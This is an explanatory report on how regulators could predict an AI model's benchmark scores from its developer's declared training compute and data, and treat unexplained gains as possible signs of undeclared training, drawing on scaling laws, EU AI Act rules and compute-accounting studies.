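# Predicting an AI model's capabilities from its developer's declared training, and detecting gains the declaration does not explain

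## The idea: working backwards from capability to training

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models often publish some account of how much computation the training took, what data they used, and which stages of training the model went through. In some places, the law requires them to keep or report such an account. This account is the model's declared training. Capability tends to rise with computation in a fairly regular way, so an outsider can use the declaration to predict roughly how well the model should do on standard tests, then run the tests and compare. The measured score minus the predicted score is the unexplained gain. A large gain may mean that the developer trained the model more than it declared, or in a way it didn't declare. It may also have innocent causes, and the main difficulty is distinguishing them from undeclared training.

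The idea is new as a regulatory tool. Researchers have proposed it only briefly, and no regulator appears to have used it. Most of the evidence on whether it could work comes from studies that measured models for other reasons.

### What training consists of

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, a program adjusts the parameters until the model is good at predicting an enormous amount of text or other data. Everything the developer does to the model afterwards is post-training. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens behaviour that scores well. Agent training is post-training on tasks that take many steps and require tools such as a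 web browser or a command line. It helps turn a model that answers questions into one that can work through a job by itself.

The usual measure of how much training a model received is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Each operation is called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation.

### Why an outsider would want to check

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risks it poses, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has an incentive to report 9 × 10^24.

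Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, note that a developer could evade these duties by under-reporting its compute or by not declaring a training run. Paperwork alone does not prevent either. A regulator can ask for one compute figure calculated from the hardware and another from the size of the model and its data, then check whether they agree. But a developer who falsifies both consistently will pass, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot detect fraud. The main alternative is to inspect the hardware through chip records, monitoring devices and access to data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think this is feasible in the long run, though many of the technologies do not exist yet.

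A rule could also restrict certain kinds of training. A government might allow narrow tools, such as programs that translate documents, and forbid general agents that act on their own. Checking compliance would then depend on what the developer says about its data and post-training, and developers may disclose little about either. In its answers for Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google declined for security reasons to name the main public datasets used to train its model.

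Anyone with access to a released model can test it, and the developer cannot easily hide what the model can do without making the product worse.

### The inference, step by step

An example with partly invented numbers shows how the reasoning runs.

1. The developer declares its training. Suppose it reports 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the European threshold, and no agent training.
2. The outsider predicts a score from that figure, using other models whose compute is known. One trend comes from Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps databases on AI models). On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of very hard science questions, accuracy rises by around 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute beyond 10^24 FLOP. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Suppose that the trend puts this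 model at 50%.
3. The outsider runs the benchmark, and the model scores 62%.
4. The gap is 12 points. Along the trend, 12 points correspond to ten times the compute, so the model performs as if its developer had spent 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold.
5. The outsider looks for other causes before reaching a verdict. The developer may have found more efficient methods. Test questions may have leaked into the training data (contamination), or the developer may have trained the model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). The harness, meaning the software that supplies a model with tools, prompts and memory during a test, may have been unusually good. If none of this accounts for the gap, undeclared training becomes a serious possibility. Even then the sensible next move is probably a question to the developer.

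The scores in this example are made up, but the slope is real. However, Epoch AI found that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 outperform older models with the same training compute. A regulator who fitted the trend to the older models would have suspected that all three had undeclared training.

### Where the proposal comes from

Erben and colleagues make the direct proposal in one paragraph. It relies on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data or compute. They point out that these laws predict how a model's error on unseen text falls as pre-training grows, and that this error in turn predicts benchmark scores. They suggest reversing the chain to estimate pre-training compute from benchmark scores, without needing the developer's secrets. "In theory", they write, a regulator could use this both to verify declared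 runs and to detect undeclared ones. Their example is a spot check on models that are, on paper, clearly below the threshold.

The paragraph by Erben and colleagues gives no margin of error or worked example, and it covers only pre-training compute. Elsewhere in the study, they warn that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, because developers now get large gains from synthetic data and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A regulator who estimated such a model's pre-training compute directly from its score would tend to guess too high.

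Epoch AI already makes this kind of estimate, but to fill gaps in its database rather than for enforcement. Many developers do not publish their training compute, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how the organisation estimates some of the missing figures. Epoch AI gathers models with known compute and known scores on many benchmarks, and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. For a model that has scores but no compute figure, it uses each benchmark's curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's score. It holds back some of the data to check that the fitted values are reasonable, and takes into account whatever else it knows about the developer's resources.

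Two of Epoch AI's precautions matter for anyone using the method as a check. For leading 2024 models, it fitted the curves only to models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more efficient, because older, less efficient models would have distorted the result. It also rules out using compute figures obtained this way in any analysis of how benchmarks relate to compute, because the reasoning would be circular. A regulator faces a worse version of the same problem, because if several developers in the reference set have under-reported their compute, their false figures shift the curve and the next developer to under-report looks normal.

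The underlying reasoning appeared earlier, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), which lists ways developers use scaling laws. One is to compare models of different sizes, infer how much of the difference in accuracy is "merely due to scale", and attribute the rest to better methods. In the paper's example, an improved technique might turn out to help as much as making the model 10% larger. This use was meant for researchers comparing results and deciding where to put their effort, a setting in which nobody has a reason to lie about model size.

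We can write the score as S = f(C × E), where C is training compute, E is the efficiency of the developer's methods relative to some reference year, and f is the fitted curve. The product C × E is called effective compute. Ganguli and colleagues take C as given and solve for E, while Erben and colleagues in effect assume E and solve for C. A regulator who doubts the declaration knows neither C nor E and can infer only their product from the score. In the example above, the extra 12 points imply ten times the expected effective compute, which could come from ten times the compute, methods ten times as efficient, or a bit more than three times each.

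An investigator with inside access can do better. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining research and development at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings of November 2026. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate. An outsider with only the scores could not have ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR was confident that it was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI.

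### What the tests measure

A single benchmark is a poor basis for inferring a model's training from its capabilities. Ganguli and colleagues stress that overall performance rises smoothly with scale while particular skills can appear abruptly, much as a seasonal average is easier to predict than the weather on a particular day. In the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model scored 80%. Someone extrapolating from the small models would have found the largest model's arithmetic score deeply suspicious.

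An outsider who wants the average can use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes by combining many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of the models that took it, so two models can be compared even if they took partly different tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on putting benchmarks on one scale this way, makes no assumption about how capability grows with training compute. That is an advantage here, because a measurement that relied on such an assumption would already contain part of the prediction it is supposed to test.

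According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. It shares the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can inflate a model's score by tuning it to popular benchmarks, and a highly specialised model can score low despite being excellent in its own field.

The best-known measure of agent skill is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated rate of success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the model a harness, runs it six times on each task, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how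 hard the tasks are, not how long the model runs. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may still succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for the last figure runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could establish an upper limit. METR calls any value above 16 hours unreliable on that set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update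 in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve, which matters when expressing an unexplained gain as a multiple. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

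### Hidden compute and hidden kinds of training

A developer can hide how much training it did or what kind, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the other. Suppose a developer accurately declares 5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, then uses 10^23 FLOP for agent training without declaring it. Total compute rises by only 2%, and the model stays well below the European threshold. Even the most confident class of estimates in Epoch AI's database has a 90% range of a factor of three in either direction, so no estimate of total compute will reveal a 2% addition. Hardware inspection might miss it too, because Baker and colleagues deliberately limit their schemes to the use of thousands of chips for several months.

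The effect on the model's capabilities may be far larger than 2%. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove the cause, but it is consistent with the view that changing the kind of training can raise scores a great deal. Such changes can also cause a second kind of mistake. A regulator who converts every unexplained gain into compute would wrongly accuse the developer in this example of hiding a huge pre-training run, and would miss the agent training it actually did.

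So detecting a hidden kind of training requires a separate test of whether the model is better at agent tasks than its other abilities would suggest. Time horizons suit this fairly well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced them, attributes their growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Agent training could plausibly improve these abilities. METR's original tasks also have answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks.

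Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the ECI for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, so one can already say that a model is stronger at mathematics than its general score suggests. Comparing a model's agent score with its general score is harder because the general index includes agent tests, among them METR's time horizons, OSWorld (desktop computer use) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work). Undeclared agent training would raise both scores and shrink the gap between them. An outsider would have to recompute the index without the agent tests before comparing the two.

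## What a developer declares, and how it becomes a compute figure

The prediction can be no better than the declaration behind it. A developer that states only that it trained a large model on public data has given an outsider nothing to calculate with. A useful declaration would contain at least:

- for each stage of training, the number of active parameters and the number of tokens the model processed (a token is a word or a piece of one);
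- the type and number of chips, how long they ran, and what share of their top speed they reached;
- the energy that training consumed;
- any existing model that the developer built on or learned from, and the origin of any machine-written training data;
- what the post-training consisted of, including whether the model practised long tasks with tools.

An outsider can estimate training compute from the parameter and token counts, and separately from the chip records. Energy use gives a third, rough estimate. Borrowed models and small post-training stages may barely change the compute figure, but they can change the expected scores a lot.

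### What European law requires

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and hand over the relevant parts when the AI Office (the Commission's body for general-purpose AI) or a national authority asks. Annex XI lists the contents, which include the compute used, the training time, the design of the model and its training process, the known or estimated energy consumption, and "other relevant details related to the training". Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model has passed or will pass the threshold, and the notice must include enough information to show this. Article 91 lets the Commission request further documents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

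Two features of this arrangement limit its use for this method. The documentation goes to authorities, not the public, so independent researchers have only what the developer chooses to publish. A developer that estimates its model's training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify the authorities, so a spot check on that model has to begin with a request.

The Act also leaves the level of detail fairly open. A single compute total would not show how much went to pre-training and how much to agent training. Erben and colleagues recommend that a notification include the chips allocated to each training phase, the expected utilisation, the size of the dataset, the shortest and longest planned duration, and the assumptions behind the compute estimate. They would have developers file when they commit the chips, when training ends, and when the model is final. The last filing matters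 most for detecting agent training, which comes late in the process.

### Counting from the model and its data

The first formula needs only the size of the model and the amount of data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training performs for each token. The forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, takes about 2 of these operations, and the backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter, takes about 4.

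Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold.

The formula leaves out the compute used by attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the same text. This compute grows with the length of the text. Most of Llama's training texts were around 8,000 tokens long, but about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. Erben and colleagues report that a detailed calculation that includes attention gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which differs from the simple figure by only about 6%. They recommend the simple formula for most purposes.

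A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token, so N has to be the number of active parameters. If the declaration gives only the total, an outsider would overestimate the compute and expect too much of the model. If the developer freezes some parameters during a stage, each of those parameters takes about 4 operations per token rather than 6.

The same formula works for later stages if the developer discloses enough about them. For Llama's supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, Erben and colleagues assume 9,000 training steps, 16,000 examples per step and 1,000 tokens per example. The result is 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the pre-training compute. They guessed the number of examples per step, because Meta's paper gives a batch size only for pre-training.

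### Counting from the hardware

The second formula starts from the machines:

C = number of chips × peak speed × running time × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second in the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieve. It is typically 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish.

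Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can do nearly 10^15 operations per second in the usual 16-bit number format, so the cluster could in theory do about 1.6 × 10^19. At that speed, 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take 27 days. They would take 67 days at a more realistic 40% utilisation, about 45 days at 60%, and about 134 days at 20%. Large training runs usually last two to four months, so the cluster size is consistent with the compute figure calculated from parameters and tokens.

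This is a weak check, though. Someone who knew only the number of chips, and assumed a run of two to four months at 20% to 60% utilisation, would get a sixfold range for the total, from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer has to supply the running time and utilisation to narrow it.

The number format also matters, because the same chip runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. An outsider who assumes the wrong format will be wrong by about a factor of two. Hardware failures matter much less. They occurred about every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3, but lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

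Erben and colleagues mostly prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, requires developers to reveal fewer trade secrets, and captures all the computation on the developer's own chips, whatever the training technique. But it cannot easily separate the computation used by different techniques when they run on the same chips. A regulator looking for undeclared agent training needs that breakdown, so it also needs the parameter method.

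### How closely the two figures should agree

Across 23 estimates from Epoch AI's database, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the methods differed by at most a factor of 2, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. On the GPQA Diamond trend from the worked example, where tenfold compute adds 12 percentage points, a 1.4-fold difference in compute changes the expected score by just under 2 points, and a twofold difference changes it by 3.6. Errors of this size are tolerable if the unexplained gain is 12 points, but not if it is 4.

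Erben and colleagues suggest treating the two figures as evidence of non-compliance if they differ by more than a factor of 10. That limit is generous, because the two methods normally agree within a factor of 2. It also works badly with their proposal to decide whether a model has passed the threshold by taking the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product). Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the hardware figure is 3 × 10^25 and the parameter figure is 3.2 × 10^24. The ratio is 9.4, just inside the limit. The geometric mean is 9.8 × 10^24, so the model falls below the threshold even though one of the developer's figures is three times the threshold.

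The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, which would give this model an even lower figure, 5.8 × 10^24. For an ordinary gap of 1.4, the choice of mean hardly matters.

The study also allows a regulator to ask for a detailed justification and to examine any significant divergence more closely, which would make sense for any gap well above 2. Until the developer explains the difference, the outsider can predict the model's scores from each figure. If the measured score is too high even for the larger figure, the mismatch in the declaration can't be the reason.

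A regulator can make both figures harder to falsify by using outside evidence. It could estimate chip hours from energy consumption, or ask the cloud company that rented out the chips. Cloud companies already collect data on their customers' use for billing, which would give an upper limit on the size of a training run. However, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so a European regulator would often need help from another government or voluntary cooperation.

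### What the figure can leave out

Developers and regulators still disagree about which computation belongs in the total. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want a broad count that includes dataset creation, teacher models and abandoned training runs, because developers could otherwise shift their spending to activities the rules exempt. Erben and colleagues would count only computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to that model.

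These arguments concern legal thresholds. For a prediction, the outsider must instead count a model's compute the same way as for the reference models behind the trend. If the reference figures exclude abandoned runs, for example, counting them for the model under test would raise its expected score and hide part of any unexplained gain. The declaration should still disclose any activity whose compute is left out of the total.

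**Reused base models.** A developer can download an open model and train it further. Casper and colleagues would exempt the compute behind free, open resources, partly because it is often impossible to trace. They suggest still counting anything the same developer released recently, for instance in the six months before the project began, since a company could otherwise publish a half-finished model to avoid counting its compute. The exemption may be sensible for a compute threshold, but it would make capability predictions too low. If a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to improve a base model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the total is 41 times the declared compute. On the GPQA Diamond trend, the prediction would be about 19 points too low, and an honest developer would appear to have hidden some training.

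If a developer used distillation, Erben and colleagues would count the compute that the stronger model, the teacher, uses during the student's training, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Casper and colleagues would count both, and they point out that DeepSeek's widely quoted cost for its V3 model left out the teacher. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's still wouldn't reliably predict the student's capabilities. Nobody has a good way to convert a teacher's compute into gains for its student, so the declaration has to name the teacher.

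**Synthetic data.** Developers use compute to train the model that writes synthetic text, to generate the text, and to train the new model on it. Erben and colleagues would count only the last of these, since other developers could reuse the text. They acknowledge that this is in tension with the Act, because recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The compute used for generation is also hard to reconstruct afterwards, because the finished dataset will look much the same whether the developer kept one answer in ten or one in a hundred. An auditor may not be able to tell which parts of the dataset a machine wrote.

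The formula 6 × N × D underestimates the compute used in reinforcement learning if D includes only the tokens used for training. For example, a model might write ten answers of equal length to each question, and the developer might train it on only one. Writing takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token and training takes another 6, so writing the ten answers takes about 20 operations for every 6 used in training. The formula counts only 6 of those roughly 26 operations, less than a quarter.

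AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game of Go by playing against itself, is a more extreme case. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and 10^11 to train on it, so counting only the training steps would miss more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would include the search, because the moves were useful mainly to the version of the program that produced them. The hardware method captures this kind of computation automatically, as long as it runs on the developer's own chips.

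**Small stages.** To save paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out the details of operations that together use less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks for them. The undeclared stage in the earlier example of hidden agent training used 2%, so the developer could omit it from the breakdown and still comply.

An example in the study shows how poorly compute measures the importance of a training stage. Tülu 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, went through a stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. The stage used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 4 × 10^25 used for the original model. It still raised the average benchmark score modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2. A declaration meant for this kind of check should list every stage, however little compute it used.

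### Overstated and vague declarations

Developers may under-report their compute, but a developer that wants to conceal agent training may prefer to overstate it, because a larger figure raises the expected score and makes a strong result look normal. A vague description of methods has a similar effect, since almost any score is compatible with it.

A more detailed declaration makes it harder to overstate compute or leave out training. A developer that overstates its compute also has to give matching figures for chips, running time, tokens and energy, some of which other companies can check. Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports that an auditor can examine, with a justification for every estimate and exemption. A list of post-training stages would be especially useful. Agent training is easy to omit from a general description with an excuse, but if the list is supposed to be complete,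 the omission makes the declaration false.

### Predictions filed before training

Another weakness of a declaration written after training is that the developer already knows the scores, so it can choose assumptions, or a description of its methods, that make them look unsurprising. The developer cannot do this with a prediction filed before training.

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a licensing scheme that includes such predictions, in which a hypothetical American agency would approve AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs. Before training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, a developer would submit the planned compute and a timeline covering pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other technique. The developer would also predict the model's performance, for example on benchmarks, at several checkpoints (saved versions of the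 unfinished model). Each prediction would have a tolerance range and a supporting argument, and the agency would probably reject an application whose arguments it could not verify.

A developer that predicted too much capability would have to install safety and security measures the model didn't need, while one that predicted too little would risk closer scrutiny or a pause in training. If a checkpoint fell outside the predicted range, the developer would have to revise its later predictions, and the agency could demand stronger safeguards if the new predictions were much higher. The agency could stop the run in an extreme case, such as when a model matched the best in the world a third of the way through training and was still improving quickly.

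The scheme is meant to keep training safe, but it would also help to locate undeclared training. A single test of the finished model shows only that its score is too high, while tests of a series of checkpoints would let an outsider see when the excess appeared. If scores stayed within range throughout pre-training and jumped afterwards, the outsider would look for undeclared training in post-training.

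Several features of the scheme limit these incentives, however. It permits wide tolerance ranges for very novel models, and a wide enough range would include almost any result. The penalty for overpredicting depends on the cost of the extra safeguards, which may be small for a developer that already has strong security. The scheme also covers only models that the developer admits will pass 10^26 FLOP. The proposed spot checks are aimed at models whose developers claim to be well below a threshold, and those developers would not have to file a prediction.

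*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) proposes prediction evaluations, in which a developer sees the results of some initial tests of its model and must forecast the results of others that it hasn't run. A regulator would write the new tests, describe them to the developer in a controlled setting where the developer could not run them on the model, and ask whether the model would pass each one. If the developer was right only about half the time, that would show it did not understand its model very well, and the regulator could require more testing or delay the release.

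Chan is interested in whether test results carry over to real use, not in whether a developer has been honest about training, but one of his suggestions fits this problem closely. He would judge a developer's forecasts by comparing them with those of a control group that knows only basic facts such as training compute and model size. An outsider working from a declaration has nearly the same information as that group. If the developer correctly forecast much higher agent scores than the control group did, it would probably know something relevant that the declaration did not contain. This could be an efficient new method or an undeclared stage of training, and the regulator could ask which.

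Chan acknowledges that running more tests might be simpler than asking developers for forecasts, and that people may be generally bad at predicting the results. Penalties for inaccurate forecasts are also difficult to set. Underestimating a dangerous ability does more harm than overestimating it, so a regulator might punish low forecasts more heavily, but developers would then learn to forecast high. Overestimates would be the worse error for detecting hidden training, because they make a suspicious score look expected. Chan suggests grading the reasoning along with the number, and penalising developers that overestimate consistently across several evaluations.

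## From compute to an expected test score

An outsider can turn a compute figure into an expected test score in two ways. They can predict the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and then convert the loss into a score, or they can fit a curve of test scores directly against compute. A developer that runs its own experiments can often predict scores to within a few points. Someone who can only compare a model with other companies' models should expect larger errors.

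### The loss formula

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the loss is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. The model's overall loss is its average loss per token over a large sample of text.

According to Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, most work on pre-training still relies on a formula from 2022:

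L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as in the compute formula.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. (It has nothing to do with the E that stood for efficiency earlier.)
- A and α describe the loss that comes from the model's limited size. A sets how large this part is, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
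- B and β do the same for the limited amount of data.

Researchers find the values of E, A, B, α and β by training many small models and fitting the formula to their losses. For example, if α is 0.3, making the model ten times larger halves the part of the loss due to size, because 10^−0.3 is about 0.5. Another tenfold increase halves that part again, so it adds ten times as many parameters as the first increase but lowers the loss by only half as much.

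The formula also shows why total compute is not quite enough to predict loss. A developer can spend 10^24 FLOP training a model with 20 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens, or one with 100 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens. The formula predicts different losses for these two models, so the outsider needs both N and D.

### Two routes to a score

Predicting a benchmark score by way of loss requires a second curve, which relates loss to the score on that particular benchmark. Researchers usually choose a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. It stays near the score expected from guessing while the loss is high, rises as the loss falls, and levels off near the maximum score.

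Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and predict accuracy from compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. C is the training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. On a test with four options, a raw score of 62.5% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, so Q is 0.5. If α is 0.3, ten times the compute raises Q to 0.71 and a hundred times raises it to 0.84, equivalent to raw scores of 78% and 88%.

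This formula has no equivalent of E, because a model could in principle answer every question correctly. Some benchmarks contain mislabelled questions, so Krajewski and colleagues also offer a version with a lower ceiling.

They tested the direct formula on models they had trained themselves, the largest with 17 billion parameters. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. Errors on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school-level maths problems). A version that uses N and D separately had an average error of 1.8 points on the runs they held back.

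Predicting the score through loss was less accurate. Its average error was 4.4 or 4.7 points, depending on the shape of the second curve, against 1.5 for the direct formula. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to the second curve amplifying any error in the predicted loss. Their largest runs used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 250 times less than the European threshold, so errors could be larger when extrapolating to models at the threshold.

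### Why loss is easier to predict than a score

Loss is an average over many small predictions, so a slight improvement in any of them lowers it. But a benchmark usually counts an answer as right or wrong, so a model can get steadily closer to solving a maths problem while its score stays at zero until it gets the whole answer right.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, measured how much damage this does to predictions. They used Delphi, a series of open models that differ mainly in scale. On GSM8K, the Delphi models score close to zero until about 10^22 FLOP, and the model trained with 10^23 FLOP scores 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to models of up to 10^20 FLOP gave a prediction 13 points too low. Adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP barely helped, and the prediction was still 12 points too low.

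To fix this, they give the small models hints. In one version, they put a worked solution in the prompt and hide some of its words. With half the words visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scores above 7%, so there is a trend to fit. They then fit one formula relating score to both compute and the amount of help, and use it to predict the large model's score with no help. Across several families of models and three hard benchmarks, this reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

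Another difficulty is that loss on general text does not depend much on any one skill, while a benchmark may test mainly one. Krajewski and colleagues trained a second series of models only on C4, a collection of web pages. These models did no better than chance on maths and code, although their scores on general questions followed the same kind of curve as before. A forecast based only on compute would have been far too high for maths. It could be too low for a developer that concentrated on maths data, which is one reason the declaration has to describe the data.

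### What the developer has and the outsider lacks

A developer can train a series of small models on the same data with the same methods, changing only the scale, so any difference between their scores is mostly due to scale. An outsider has to fit a curve to models from many companies, which used different data, designs and post-training.

Within a controlled series of models, loss can predict accuracy very well. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models with 14 million to 600 million parameters fall on a single curve of accuracy against loss for each task, even though some were trained on the same text repeatedly and others on paraphrases of it.

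The relationship is much weaker between models from different companies. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text. The correlation between this ranking and the models' ranking on six hard benchmarks was only 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

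Patel and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.81 by measuring how well each model predicts the words of an expert's solution. But this measurement would not help much in checking a declaration, because it comes from the finished model. Undeclared training would probably improve it along with the benchmark score, so the predicted score would rise with the actual one. The outsider needs a prediction that depends only on what the developer declared.

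In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment much closer to the outsider's situation. They fitted a formula to 12 versions of two Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and used it to predict the scores of five other models in arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation. The predictions were off by an average of 1.9 points on a 100-point scale for Llama-2-70B, which comes from the same family, and by 6.8 points for the other four models, one from Alibaba and three from Google.

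The largest error was for Google's Gemma-2-2B, which scored 26 points higher than predicted in common-sense reasoning. The error for the larger Gemma-2-9B was only 5 points, so the difference between Google's methods and Meta's does not fully explain the larger error. In arithmetic, all four models from other companies scored higher than predicted, by 2 to 7 points. Like DeepSeek-R1 and the other recent models discussed earlier, they are newer than the models the trend is based on, and better data or methods may well explain the difference.

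The same study shows that the number of worked examples in the prompt can change a score considerably. An outsider therefore has to give the test the same way as whoever tested the reference models, or the difference in prompts will affect the gap.

An outsider can gain some of the developer's advantage if a company releases several sizes of the same model. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied their hints to the Qwen and Gemma families, predicting the largest model's score from the smaller ones. The method requires only worked solutions to the test questions and access to the models. It could reveal extra training given only to the largest model. If the company gave the whole family the same undeclared training, the smaller models' scores would rise too, and the largest model's score would look normal.

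### How often predictions work

Researchers disagree about how predictable benchmark scores are, even when they control the training. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much, or showed no trend.

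This finding conflicts less with Krajewski and colleagues' small errors than it seems to. Lourie and colleagues looked for scores that follow a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and they counted a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular. Krajewski and colleagues' formula can fit such a rise. They also chose 12 popular benchmarks, trained on a mixture that included maths and code, and excluded from the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. They describe their claims as conditional on the data and training recipe, and on enough compute for a trend to appear.

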